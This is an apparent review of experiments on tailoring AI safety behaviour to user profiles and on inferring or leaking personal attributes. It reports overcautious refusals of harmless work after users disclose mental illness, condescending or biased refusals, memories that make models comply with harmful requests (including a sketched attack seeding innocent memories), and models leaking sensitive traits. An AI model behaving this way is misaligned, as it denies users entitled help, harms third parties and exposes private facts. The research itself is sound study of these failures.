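Newer models don't necessarily use a profile well when given one. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task with clearer right answers than student advice. The model receives a prescription and a patient profile with 20 fields, such as allergies, kidney function, pregnancy and current medicines. It has to decide whether the prescription is safe and say which of 17 risks apply. For example, antibiotics called cephalosporins can be risky for a patient who is allergic to penicillin. The benchmark has 5,001 invented cases covering 87 drugs, and about half of the safe cases look risky at first sight.

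Before any special training, removing the profile hardly changed the models' accuracy. The models differed mainly in how cautious they were with everybody. Llama 3.3 70B caught 88.1% of unsafe prescriptions but raised false alarms on 33.4% of safe ones. MedGemma, which was trained on medical text, caught 92.3% and raised false alarms on 38.6%. The team concludes that medical training had taught MedGemma about drugs but had not trained it to check them against the patient. These models were all fairly small and openly available, so the largest commercial ones might do better.

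Khosravi's team then trained several of the models on worked examples that linked each risk to the relevant field in the profile, and trained matching versions on the same cases without the profile. The models with profiles were 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Without the profile, a model could catch the dangerous prescriptions only by flagging many safe ones too. This is about the best evidence available that knowing a user's health can make a system both safer and less restrictive. The team confirmed it by swapping different patients' profiles, which sharply reduced the trained models' performance.

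The most reliable training method resembles the remedy for U-SafeBench. The model goes through the 17 risks one by one, and for each it writes down the evidence from the profile before deciding whether the risk applies. Training Qwen3 14B this way raised its accuracy from 84.1% to 94.5% and reduced its false alarms from 15.0% to 7.2%. False alarms did not fall when the researchers instead put a ready-made check into the prompt, so it seems to matter that the model works through the check itself.

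Medical students reviewed about a tenth of the cases and mostly agreed with the labels, but the cases are tidier than real medical records. On data from real patients, the trained models found most of the hazards but also flagged several irrelevant ones per patient, and only 27% to 41% of the specific risks they named were right. Khosravi and her co-authors suspect that the models learned from the simple invented profiles to treat a detailed history as dangerous in itself. If so, people with long medical records would get the most unnecessary warnings, although they also have the most to gain from correct ones. The team advises against using the models in clinical care without physician oversight.

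### When a system has to find the attributes itself

All these studies give the model a finished profile. Wu and colleagues tested what happens when a system must extract the profile from conversation, as PSG-Agent's profile miner does. Another component in PSG-Agent then uses the profile to write safety rules for that user, such as forbidden actions, tool limits and response style. Other components check the agent's plan, tool use and final answer against these rules.

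The researchers wrote 132 cases by hand in which a small change to the user's profile would reverse the right decision. GPT-4o expanded these to about 2,900 and invented a chat history for each, with clues to everything in the profile. PSG-Agent made the right decision in 79.7% of cases. GPT-4o on its own was right in 61.9% when it saw only the request, and 61.7% when it also saw the chat history. So the history didn't improve GPT-4o's decisions until PSG-Agent turned it into explicit attributes and rules.

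PSG-Agent's advantage came mostly from catching more of the requests it should refuse. It caught 61.6% of them, compared with 24.6% for GPT-4o given the chat history. When it refused, it was right 93.9% of the time.

This doesn't prove that the profile caused the improvement. PSG-Agent also reasons in more stages than GPT-4o does in a single prompt, and the extra reasoning could have helped by itself. The main component tests remove the later stages one at a time, but not the profile miner. Giving GPT-4o the correct profile directly would have been a useful comparison.

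The profile miner's accuracy varied a good deal with the kind of attribute:

| What the profile miner extracted | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Health and psychological conditions | 89.3% |
| Profession, finances, education and location | 72.9% |
| Age, gender and marital status | 68.5% |
| Personality and emotional state | 61.5% |

Wu and his co-authors attribute the high accuracy for health to people mentioning their conditions outright. But a model wrote the benchmark's chats to reflect a profile, so the simulated users may do this more often than real users would. Even at this accuracy, about one health entry in ten would be wrong. Emotional state is harder to extract, but it can matter more than a diagnosis, as in the zolpidem example.

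CASTLE provides some evidence that a user's current situation matters more than lasting facts about them. Jia and colleagues compared how much different attributes improved the answers in 500 scenarios. Emotional and educational attributes helped more than personality or background facts such as age and gender. The most useful single attribute was whether the student had recently succeeded or failed at something, which raised the average score from 2.18 to 3.90 out of 5. A student could mention a failed exam in the question itself, and an assistant could use that fact once without storing it. The sample was fairly small and the scoring system rewards empathy, so the result may not carry over to questions about medicines, where a kidney condition matters regardless of the patient's mood.

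### What identity adds to a list of preferences

None of the experiments so far isolates religion, and most leave it out. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) does include it, in a system that changes what an image generator will draw according to a profile of the user. The paper also compares the profile with an explicit list of what the user wants to avoid, so it is the most direct test available of whether a system needs to know who the user is.

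The team began by inventing 1,000 users, choosing an age, gender, religion, mental health and physical health for each. They then had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, guess which kinds of content such a person would want to ban or allow. The guesses cover seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexuality, shocking content and propaganda. The team left illegal activity, political misinformation and copyright infringement out of the personalized training because they thought these needed the same limits for everyone. Five of the invented users serve as examples:

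| Simulated user | What the profile bans |
|---|---|
| Man, 35, with impaired hearing | Only non-consensual content |
| Woman, 60, Christian, with depression | Self-harm and sexuality |
| Man, 20, Christian, with depression | Much the same, but he tolerates some violence |
| Man, 19, Buddhist, with impaired vision | Hate, propaganda and violence |
| Girl, 5, with an intellectual disability | All seven categories |

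Next, the team created pairs of images for training. For a concept such as a riot, a language model wrote one prompt that showed it explicitly and another that kept the scene but removed the harmful element. An image generator then produced a picture from each prompt. The harmless picture was preferred if the user's profile banned violence, and the violent one was preferred if the profile allowed violence and the prompt included it. The dataset, Sage, has 44,100 pairs.

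To give the image generator information about a user, the team summarized the user's profile in a sentence or two, passed the summary through a language model, and kept the model's internal representation of it, a vector of 4,096 numbers (16 KB). Similar descriptions produce similar vectors, so the system can also handle users who were not in the training data.

The image generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. At each step, a mechanism called cross-attention calculates how each part of the picture should depend on the words of the prompt. Lei's team left this mechanism unchanged and added a second one beside it, the adapter, which does the same calculation with the user's vector. If A_t is the result for the text and A_u the result for the user, the model continues with their sum:

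Z′ = A_t + A_u

The same prompt can therefore produce different images for different users. Only the adapter needs training, and it slows image generation by about 6%.

Training compares the new model with a frozen copy of the original. Both try to predict the noise in the preferred image x⁺ and in the rejected image x⁻. If ℓ is the new model's error and ℓ₀ the original's, the quantity of interest is

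Δ = [ℓ(x⁺) − ℓ₀(x⁺)] − [ℓ(x⁻) − ℓ₀(x⁻)]

Δ is negative when the new model has improved more on the preferred image than on the rejected one. Training adjusts the adapter to lower Δ, which makes the model more likely to produce the kind of picture that user prefers.

To find out which part of the profile accounted for the results, the team trained three versions of the system on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image model. One used only the personal attributes, one used only the explicit lists of banned and allowed categories, and one used both. The pass rate is the share of images that contain nothing the user bans and show any allowed content the prompt asked for. The unsafe-image rate is the share of images in which another model detected harmful content of any kind.

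| Version | Pass rate | Unsafe-image rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Personal attributes only | 38.4% | 51.2% |
| Explicit content categories only | 51.2% | 29.4% |
| Both | 64.3% | 26.6% |

The user's list of explicit categories alone achieved about 95% of the full system's reduction in unsafe images. Adding age, religion and health lowered the rate of unsafe images by only another 2.8 percentage points, but it raised the pass rate by 13 points. Lei and his co-authors interpret this as a sign that the profile helps the model judge how strictly to apply the list.

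That interpretation is doubtful because, in the training data, whether a user preferred the harmful picture depended only on the list of categories they banned or allowed. Their religion could add no further information. The longer description may have been easier for the image model to use. The judge may also have contributed. GPT-4.1-mini, which had predicted the users' preferences, also decided whether each image passed, and it was given the user's profile. It could have favoured images that matched its own predictions of what a 60-year-old Christian woman would like.

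The experiment also unusually favoured using identity attributes, because a language model had derived the preferences from them. Even so, a system given only the attributes did much worse than one given only the preferences. Real people's preferences are probably harder to predict from their attributes. For example, a 60-year-old woman with depression might paint pictures about her illness, and a man's impaired vision doesn't explain why he would want to avoid propaganda.

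For the same reason, the benchmark cannot show that real members of any group have the preferences it assigns to them. Three experts reviewed 300 examples, judging only whether the harmful images showed the harmful concept and whether the rewritten prompts removed it. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In another check, experts judged whether images fitted the profile's list, and they agreed with GPT-4.1-mini's pass-or-fail decisions in 84.2% of 120 cases. Neither check tested whether the list fitted the person. To test that, researchers would need to ask Christians, Buddhists and people with depression what they want to avoid, and compare their answers with the model's guesses.

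Wrong guesses can make people less safe as well as annoy them. Self-harm is one of the categories that a profile can allow, and when it does, the training rewards the model for drawing it, so a wrong guess could remove a protection that somebody needed. Lei and colleagues recommend a safety floor for objectively harmful content such as child sexual abuse material. To avoid stereotyping, they also advise real systems to prefer settings that users choose themselves over automated guesses from demographics. A user could make those choices with seven yes-or-no answers, which would take seven bits and reveal nothing directly about religion or depression, whereas the 16 KB vector comes from a summary of a profile that can include both.

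## Experiments on the side effects of disclosure

The experiments in the previous section mostly gave a model a fact that mattered to the request, such as an allergy or a failed exam. In real use, an assistant also has stored facts that are irrelevant to the request. An assistant that remembers a user's depression so that it can be careful about sleeping pills still has that memory when the user wants to book a train. Any harm this causes counts toward H₁, the expected harm once the assistant knows the attribute, so it reduces the gain G.

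### One sentence about mental health

In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Caglar Yildirim tested how an agent's behavior changes when the user mentions a mental health condition. The tests used AgentHarm, a benchmark of 176 multi-step tasks that require tools. Each task has a malicious version and a harmless one.

Yildirim ran every task in three ways. In the first, the agent received only the task. In the second, the task followed a short biography of a user who works as a project coordinator, reads, watches movies and sometimes travels. The third added one sentence to the biography: "I have a mental health condition." GPT-4o graded how much of each task the agent completed, so a high score is good on harmless tasks and bad on malicious ones. A run counted as a refusal if the agent refused at any point.

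The eight models included several leading models from late 2025. The table gives some of the results as percentages, first with no biography, then with an ordinary biography, and then with a biography that includes a disclosure.

| Model and type of task | Score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, harmless | 62.3 → 55.7 → 51.9 | 11.4 → 15.3 → 15.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, harmless | 59.5 → 50.7 → 44.6 | 27.8 → 38.1 → 46.0 |
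| Claude Haiku 4.5, harmless | 64.2 → 54.6 → 51.4 | 19.3 → 27.8 → 32.4 |
| GPT-5.2, malicious | 10.1 → 7.8 → 8.7 | 48.9 → 52.8 → 59.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2, malicious | 38.9 → 32.1 → 29.2 | 47.7 → 56.8 → 61.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, malicious | 51.8 → 46.9 → 45.1 | 35.2 → 38.1 → 43.2 |

Much of the change came from having any biography. Averaged over the eight models, the ordinary biography lowered scores on harmless tasks by 4.0 percentage points, and the mental health disclosure lowered them by another 3.1. It is surprising that details such as an interest in movies would make an agent perform worse. Without the ordinary biography condition, researchers would have attributed the whole drop to the disclosure.

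With so many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance, so Yildirim applied a standard correction. On harmless tasks, the ordinary biography's effect on scores remained significant after the correction for four of the eight models (Claude Opus 4.5, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2). On malicious tasks, it remained significant only for DeepSeek 3.2. The additional effect of the disclosure on scores or refusals did not remain significant for any model on either type of task. The biography and disclosure together had a significant effect on scores for five models on harmless tasks and four on malicious ones.

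Claude Opus 4.5 clearly did worse with the full text than with none, but the drop of about 6 points when the disclosure was added could be chance. However, all eight models scored lower on harmless tasks with the disclosure than without it. If the disclosure had no effect and the models were independent, they would all move in the same direction only about once in 128 tries. The models weren't fully independent because they worked on the same tasks, but a small real effect still seems more likely than none.

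Yildirim also tested three of the models with "a chronic health condition" and "a physical disability" in place of the mental health condition. On harmless tasks, neither had a reliable effect, while the mental health sentence lowered scores by 3.6 points for DeepSeek 3.2 and 5.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These two drops are significant when the correction covers only these three models, but not in the main analysis, where it covers eight. The evidence that models treat mental health differently from other health conditions is therefore weak.

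The extra caution may come from stigma, from models treating the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability and applying stricter rules, or from certain words triggering a safety filter. Yildirim doesn't claim to know which. When a standard adversarial prompt accompanied the malicious tasks, the extra caution became unreliable and varied widely between models.

### Harmless memories that excuse harmful requests

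Personal context can also make a model less careful. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* measures this with the PS-Bench benchmark. The researchers gave five memory systems long records of everyday conversation for ten fictional users, and each system selected what to save. They then sent the same harmful requests to agents with and without these memories. The agents with memories retrieved three for each request. The requests covered eight areas, including self-harm, medical and financial wrongdoing, abuse and privacy. Another model judged whether each response was harmful.

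With memories, the average rate of harmful responses rose in all 25 combinations of five models and five memory systems. The relative increases ranged from 15.8% for GPT-4o-mini (from 23.1% to 26.8% of responses) to 243.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 (from 9.0% to 30.9%). On self-harm, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful responses to 1% of requests without memories and to between 20% and 40% with them, depending on the memory system.

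None of the memories was malicious or false, but they seem to have supplied an innocent reason for the request. In the paper's opening example, an agent that remembers a user's hiking trips mistakes a harmful request for a question about campfires. In one small model, Qwen3-8B, adding memories moved the internal representation of harmful requests closer to that of harmless ones.

The content of the memories mattered more than the amount. When the researchers added conversations about a single theme, such as depression, illness, loneliness or money trouble, harmful responses increased mainly for requests related to that theme. A memory of depression would therefore most impair the model's judgement in the conversations where safety personalization was supposed to make it help. The researchers also tested requests reworded to fit each user's life. Harmful responses increased most for a user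 who had lost close family and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, while one of the smallest increases was for a user who mostly discussed daily routines.

To fix this, the team had the agent look for memories that might excuse a request, then remind itself not to use them as excuses. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell to about 19% for two memory systems, below the 23.1% without memories. For a third system, the rate fell only to 24.1%, and answers to ordinary questions about the user got noticeably worse.

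Some of the conversations in PS-Bench are synthetic, each harmful request stands alone, and several of the models are now old. The comparison also lacks a control like Yildirim's ordinary biography, so some of the increase might come from longer prompts, although the tests with themes suggest that this isn't the main cause.

The two studies appear to contradict each other, since personal context made models more cautious in one and less cautious in the other. They used different models and tasks, but the relevance of the context may also explain the difference. Yildirim's biography was unrelated to the tasks, so it offered no innocent explanation for a malicious request, whereas PS-Bench retrieved the memories most relevant to each request, which could supply one. If this is right, developers can't assume that adding a sensitive attribute will make a system stricter, even for the people they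 are trying to protect.

### Worse answers for some users

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered the misconception questions less accurately when the biography described someone who had little education or was not a native English speaker.

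Claude 3 Opus also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. It refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on subjects such as nuclear power, anatomy and women's health, although it answered the same questions correctly for other users. The researchers accept that some of their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect.

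Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, studied refusals by GPT-3.5. It refused 76% of requests for conservative arguments from users who said they were liberal and 44% from those who said they were conservative. For liberal arguments, it refused 40% of requests from liberals and 68% from conservatives. It was more likely to refuse requests for restricted information if the user was young, female or Asian American. It also treated users more like conservatives if they supported an American football team with more conservative fans.

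These gaps are larger than most users would have seen, because the team kept only requests that the model sometimes refused. For requests for restricted information, refusal rates also differed between two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, so some of the apparent effect of ethnicity may have come from the wording of the biographies.

Both studies tested models that are now outdated, but newer studies still find differences. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models political questions with biographies of the people asking. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, refused 29.7% of them, and its refusal rate varied by 17 percentage points with the user's race. Among newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% overall and GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4%. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 12B refused more often when users stated their race and less often when their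 dialect implied it. The comparison used only prompts on which the model's refusals varied. Users who don't state their race may therefore still get different treatment because of how they write.

Religion also had an effect in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The study built requests for help with illegal acts from Chinese and American court cases and added facts about the user. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were more likely to help users who said they were not religious than users who said they were religious. The confidence intervals for this gap ranged from about 1 to 7 percentage points. In the American cases, GPT-4o and o3-mini also helped non-White users more often than White users.

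Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first draws on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, which described some groups as less moral or less capable. The model gave those groups more help with illegal activities. The second is that training meant to stop models from disadvantaging minorities may have made the models too willing to say yes.

### When the answer is kind but wrong about the user

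In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people in distress and found a subtler problem that refusal rates don't capture. They collected 1,154 social media posts that expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 153 that expressed distress without either. They put a sentence such as "I'm Muslim" or "I'm an immigrant" in front of each post and sent the combined text to six models. They compared nine marginalized identities with four majority ones, two occupations and no disclosure.

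For the suicidal posts, identity made little difference to the usual measures of safety. Refusal rates for marginalized and majority identities differed by at most 2 percentage points in all but one comparison, and the models recognized suicide risk and gave crisis contacts at nearly the same rates for both groups.

The explanations did change, even though none of the posts themselves mentioned these identities. Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed the user's distress to their identity in 4.6% of replies to marginalized users in one collection of posts and 8.7% in another, compared with 0.5% and 0.3% for majority users. For immigrants, the figures were 14% and 34%. One person had written about rent, surgery and their relationship, and when they said they were an immigrant, the reply mentioned worries about immigration status instead of money. In another case, a reply about the user's shame over her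 emotions became one about shame over her bisexuality. No model did this in more than 1.6% of replies to Muslim users.

Disclosure also had a possible benefit. Between 15% and 28% of replies to LGBTQ+ users mentioned a specialized service such as the Trevor Project, a crisis organisation for young LGBTQ+ people. Fewer than 3% of replies to immigrants mentioned a service for immigrants, even though the models were most likely to treat their identity as the problem. When given instructions developed with a clinician, the models almost stopped giving the unsupported explanations and included crisis contacts in at least 93% of replies. But they also engaged less with users' identities in general.

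In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.3 50 real questions about mental health, each with the same wording from a straight user and from an LGBTQIA+ user. ChatGPT never refused. It mentioned the user's identity for 39 of the 50 questions in the LGBTQIA+ version and for 2 in the straight version. The researchers judged the attention to identity unnecessary for 9 questions and stereotyped for 2. One gay man asked only about depression caused by chronic pain, and the reply made assumptions about how gay men cope. The team ran each question three times and counted a behaviour if it appeared at least once, so these behaviours would appear less often in a single conversation.

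In the study's oddest reply, ChatGPT answered a woman as though she were worried about being bisexual. She had disclosed nothing about her sexuality and had asked whether her medication could be causing the voices in her head. The researchers used a new chat each time, but ChatGPT's memory can carry information between chats, so the reply might have drawn on another test question. If so, it shows how a false memory could lead ChatGPT to give an irrelevant answer to someone with an urgent medical problem.

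Disclosure can also change the advice itself. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) turned 12 stereotypes about autism into everyday choices, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks. They collected 345,000 responses from six models, most from 2024. When users said they were autistic, the models more often advised them to avoid social events, confrontation, new experiences and romance. The team also interviewed 11 autistic people. Some found this advice supportive, while others found it infantilizing and worried that it would discourage people from getting the company they needed.

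### Reasons to hide an attribute or invent one

A user with a mental health condition who wanted Claude Opus 4.5 to finish a harmless task would have done best to say nothing about themselves. The rationality test is meant to detect this kind of failure. Wohn and colleagues cite earlier research in which some autistic people told chatbots about their autism to get more relevant advice, while others kept it to themselves because they feared stigma or a leak.

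Concealment affects users unequally. Users can't see the answer they would have received without the disclosure, so only those who experiment or follow the research are likely to notice a difference. Those users can leave the attribute out of a new chat, while people who trust the assistant more, or know less about it, will keep getting worse service. If the people with the most to fear stay silent, the system loses the chance to protect them while still keeping records on everyone else.

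The incentive reverses when claiming an attribute unlocks help that the system would otherwise refuse. Wang and colleagues warn that people with bad intentions could adopt whatever identity gets them more illegal help. A modest number of false claims can make such claims unreliable. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users have an attribute that makes certain restricted content safe for them, and all 100 say so. If a tenth of the other 900 users also claim it, the system receives 190 claims, of which only 53% are true. The users who lie probably want the content most, so they may be more dangerous than the average user.

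A developer could ask users to prove a diagnosis or an age, but that usually means collecting a medical record or an identity document, which is more dangerous to store than the original claim. It is much safer to accept unverified claims only when they make the system stricter, since hardly anyone would fake a kidney condition to get more warnings about painkillers. PS-Bench suggests that this rule is hard to follow, because a model may become less strict after reading a personal fact that nobody intended as a reason to loosen its restrictions. An attacker who understood this could mention an innocent hobby a few weeks before the attack instead of claiming a profession or a diagnosis.

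### Telling protection from discrimination

A higher refusal rate for one group could be protection or discrimination. Refusing to give a dangerous dose to someone who is suicidal may save their life, while refusing to do harmless office work for the same person denies them help and protects nobody. Benchmarks that reward refusal would count the first as a success but could not detect the harm in the second. Wohn and colleagues similarly argue that a difference between two test conditions doesn't by itself show that anyone was harmed.

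A better measure is the gain G, calculated from answers to the same requests with and without the disclosure, with insults and wrong explanations also counted as harm. Treating people differently after they disclose protects them if G is positive and harms them if it is negative, whatever the developer intended. Researchers should report G separately for requests where the attribute matters and requests where it doesn't. Otherwise, a large benefit on a few questions about medicines could hide a small loss on hundreds of everyday tasks.

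Malicious requests need different treatment, because much of the harm falls on other people. A fraud does the same damage to its victim whether or not the fraudster has a mental health condition. The extra refusals that Yildirim found on malicious tasks may have prevented some harm, but refusing everyone would prevent more without singling out a group. Wang and colleagues consider receiving more help with illegal acts a disadvantage because it exposes people to prosecution, though others might see it as leniency. Either way, the victim's losses are a reason to apply the same limits to every user.

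Because people want different things, an outside judge alone can't settle the matter for personal advice. Wohn and colleagues tested how advice changed when users stated a trait directly, such as poor social skills, and then checked whether disclosing autism had the same effect. If it does, the model is treating a stereotype as a fact about that user. Autistic users can say for themselves whether they find parties exhausting or want to go out more.

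None of these experiments followed real users to see what happened to them. Models graded most of the answers, and researchers graded the rest. Goel and colleagues found that stating a marginalized identity hardly improved the general measures of suicide safety and made unsupported explanations more common. Some LGBTQ+ users also learned of a service that might suit them better. Whether that outweighs the unsupported explanations depends on how many of them would call the service and whether it would help, neither of which can be determined from a transcript.

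## Experiments on inferring attributes and re-identifying people

People who don't disclose an attribute may still reveal it by accident. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) were the first to measure broadly how well language models guess personal facts from ordinary writing. In one example, someone complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

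The team labelled 520 Reddit profiles by hand for eight attributes, which did not include religion, ethnicity, health or sexuality. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It cost about a hundredth as much as human readers. The figures cover only attributes that a human reader had worked out with reasonable confidence, so they don't measure how often a random user's posts reveal one.

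Removing obvious identifiers only partly prevented GPT-4 from inferring personal attributes. After a commercial tool removed places, names, dates and ages from the comments, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%. The tool worked best on facts that people stated outright. On the clues that human readers had found hardest, accuracy across all the attributes tested fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%.

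### What chatbot conversations reveal

More recent studies use conversations with chatbots. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analysed the complete ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated along with survey answers about themselves. An open model, Llama 3.3 70B, removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then predicted each user's age, gender and country from the remaining messages.

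The results are F1 scores, which combine how often the guesses are right with how many members of each group the model finds. Out of a perfect score of 1, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Given only the first 5% of each history, it scored about 0.70 for both country and gender. Country may have been fairly easy to infer, since the filter did not target every local reference and many of the Brazilians could be identified by their use of Portuguese.

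Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tested whether a model could infer personal attributes, including health and sexuality, from conversations. They took 240 profiles from an American health survey and told one model to play each person in a chat about their troubles and to treat personal information as private by default. A second model played the chatbot. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and tried to infer 21 attributes, guessing only where it found some evidence.

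The table shows accuracy for the first two studies named in its header and F1 scores for the third. The numbers in brackets are how many conversations led to a guess.

| Attribute | Staab and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zaman and Garimella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 97.8% | 100% (61) | 0.76 |
| Age | 78.3% | 86.7% (113) | 0.51 |
| Location or country | 86.2% | – | 0.86 |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | – | – |
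| Relationship status | 91.5% | 93.5% (107) | – |
| Education | 67.8% | 58.2% (67) | 0.78, India only |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 64.8% (108) | – |
| Income | 62.5% | 37.5% (8) | 0.56, India only |
| Religion | – | – | 0.71, India only |
| Sexual orientation | – | 93.0% (43) | – |
| Mental health conditions | – | 94.9% (234) | – |

The results for religion and sexual orientation are weaker than they look. The score for religion comes from 212 Indian users. If about 80% of them were Hindu, as in India as a whole, guessing "Hindu" for everyone would also score about 0.71. Predictions from YouTube searches scored higher, at 0.83, because people look up prayers and rituals there. Similarly, most American adults are straight, so a program that always guessed "straight" might come close to 93%. A more useful figure would be the share of gay and bisexual users whom the model identifies.

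The result for mental health has a different weakness. A model would be expected to find mental health conditions in a conversation about mental health, and the simulated users were unusually forthcoming about them. GPT-5.4 found evidence of how depressed the user was in 86% of the synthetic conversations but only 27% of real counselling transcripts. It found evidence of sexual orientation in 18% of the synthetic conversations and 32% of the real ones, so real people may reveal it more often than the simulation suggests. Both sets revealed roughly nine attributes per conversation. Exposure hardly varied with the user's level of distress and only weakly with the length of the conversation.

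None of these studies gives an accuracy figure for ethnicity. Zaman and Garimella collected data on caste but left it out of the tests because they feared legitimizing automated caste profiling. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?*, report that models such as GPT-5 infer ethnicity from a user's name without being asked. The models also infer gender from the user's sport, and are more likely to suggest nursing to someone who does ballet than to someone who wrestles.

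A developer may hold information about a sensitive attribute that no field in its database records. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that an internal dimension of the system that recommends accounts on the social network X tracked users' left-right politics, although they know of no sign that X's engineers intended this. They argue that European law protects inferred attributes as well as collected ones.

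### Who gets misread

The mistakes in these guesses follow a pattern. In the donated ChatGPT histories, the model mistook 165 of the 360 women for men and correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country. Of its 124 guesses of countries outside the study, 113 were the United States or Britain. Its written explanations show that it made these mistakes because it treated technical questions as a sign of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American, and an interest in modern software as a sign of youth.

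A model that takes a woman for a man has not discovered her gender, but the error can still harm her. An assistant that relied on such guesses to decide who gets warnings about medicines in pregnancy would miss about half of the women. In the condition above, these mistakes add to W, the harm from getting an attribute wrong. The guesses may also create false records about people who don't fit the stereotypes, while still taking away the privacy of those who do.

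### Clues that reach other people

In the experiments described so far, the person making the inference could read the user's own writing. Someone who sees only the messages an assistant sends can also learn a good deal about the user.

In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five current models the stored memories of ten invented users and had the models answer routine messages about hotels, travel, meals and meetings. In each test, three of the memories pointed to one sensitive attribute. Another model then read only the reply and offered up to three guesses about the sender. The ten attributes were type 1 diabetes, high blood pressure, pregnancy, insomnia, irritable bowel syndrome, gout, Judaism, Islam, financial distress and low income. The benchmark doesn't cover ethnicity or sexuality.

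In one test, a coordinator asks whether the user can attend a conference and whether the hotel needs to know anything. GPT-6.1 Sol accepts and asks for a refrigerator to store insulin. The reply doesn't mention diabetes, but a reader's first guess would be that the user has it.

The next table shows how often replies named the attribute and how often the reader guessed it. The first figure is for an instruction to personalize the reply, and the second is for one that also told the model not to overshare.

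| Model | Reply names the attribute | Reader guesses the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% → 0.0% | 40.8% → 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% → 0.9% | 26.1% → 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% → 0.0% | 19.4% → 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% → 2.9% | 55.7% → 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% → 14.7% | 61.3% → 37.4% |

These figures count only tasks that the model could complete without using the sensitive memories. The figures for guesses also subtract how often the reader named the attribute when the model had no such memories, so lucky guesses don't explain them. But each test counted as a leak if any of five replies revealed the attribute, so a single reply would leak less often.

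The gap between the two columns is partly due to a narrow definition of naming an attribute. A reply that says the user keeps kosher doesn't count as naming Judaism because it contains none of the listed words, but most readers would infer that the user is Jewish. Other clues are subtler, such as a low-salt meal, a seat near the toilets or a request to be back before sundown on Friday.

Storing the attribute less explicitly made little difference. When GPT-6.1 Sol was told not to overshare, the reader's first guess was right in 21.0% of tests if the model's memories named the attribute, and in 20.6% if they contained only evidence of it, such as insulin purchases. Telling the model to reason for longer didn't reliably help either.

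A memory used for safety personalization can therefore put the user at risk each time the assistant writes to someone else, even if nobody steals it. If each message had an independent 2% chance of revealing the attribute to its recipient, the user would have a 64% chance of at least one leak over 50 messages. Not every recipient is dangerous, but a user who hides their religion from an employer might reasonably worry about an assistant that arranges their business trips.

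Someone watching the network may be able to infer something about a user without reading any messages, because encryption hides what people send to an agent but not the size and timing of the data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, found that agents produce recognizable traffic patterns as they search the web, run code or draw pictures. A classifier could tell with 86.7% accuracy which of 50 agents someone was using.

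The team then tried to infer which of 12 occupational groups people belonged to, based on the agents they used. The correct group was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs where language models are especially useful, and for 58.9% across all jobs. Three random guesses would include the correct group 25% of the time. For 49 real people, the team based its guesses on the agents they preferred to use, and the figure was 69.1%.

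They tested only one attribute, occupation. They suggest that repeated use of a diagnostic agent could reveal an illness, which is plausible, although a doctor might produce the same traffic.

### How a record without a name can point to one person

Re-identification means linking a record without a name to the person it describes. Inferring an attribute does not by itself reveal who the person is. Attackers usually re-identify people through quasi-identifiers, which are facts such as birth date, postcode and sex that many people share separately but few share in combination. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* models an attacker who starts with a record and looks for the person. An attacker can also start with someone they know, such as an employee or a former partner, and look for that person's record.

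The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used these three facts to find the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in data without names. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) recount in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that Sweeney also showed the same three facts could single out 87% of Americans.

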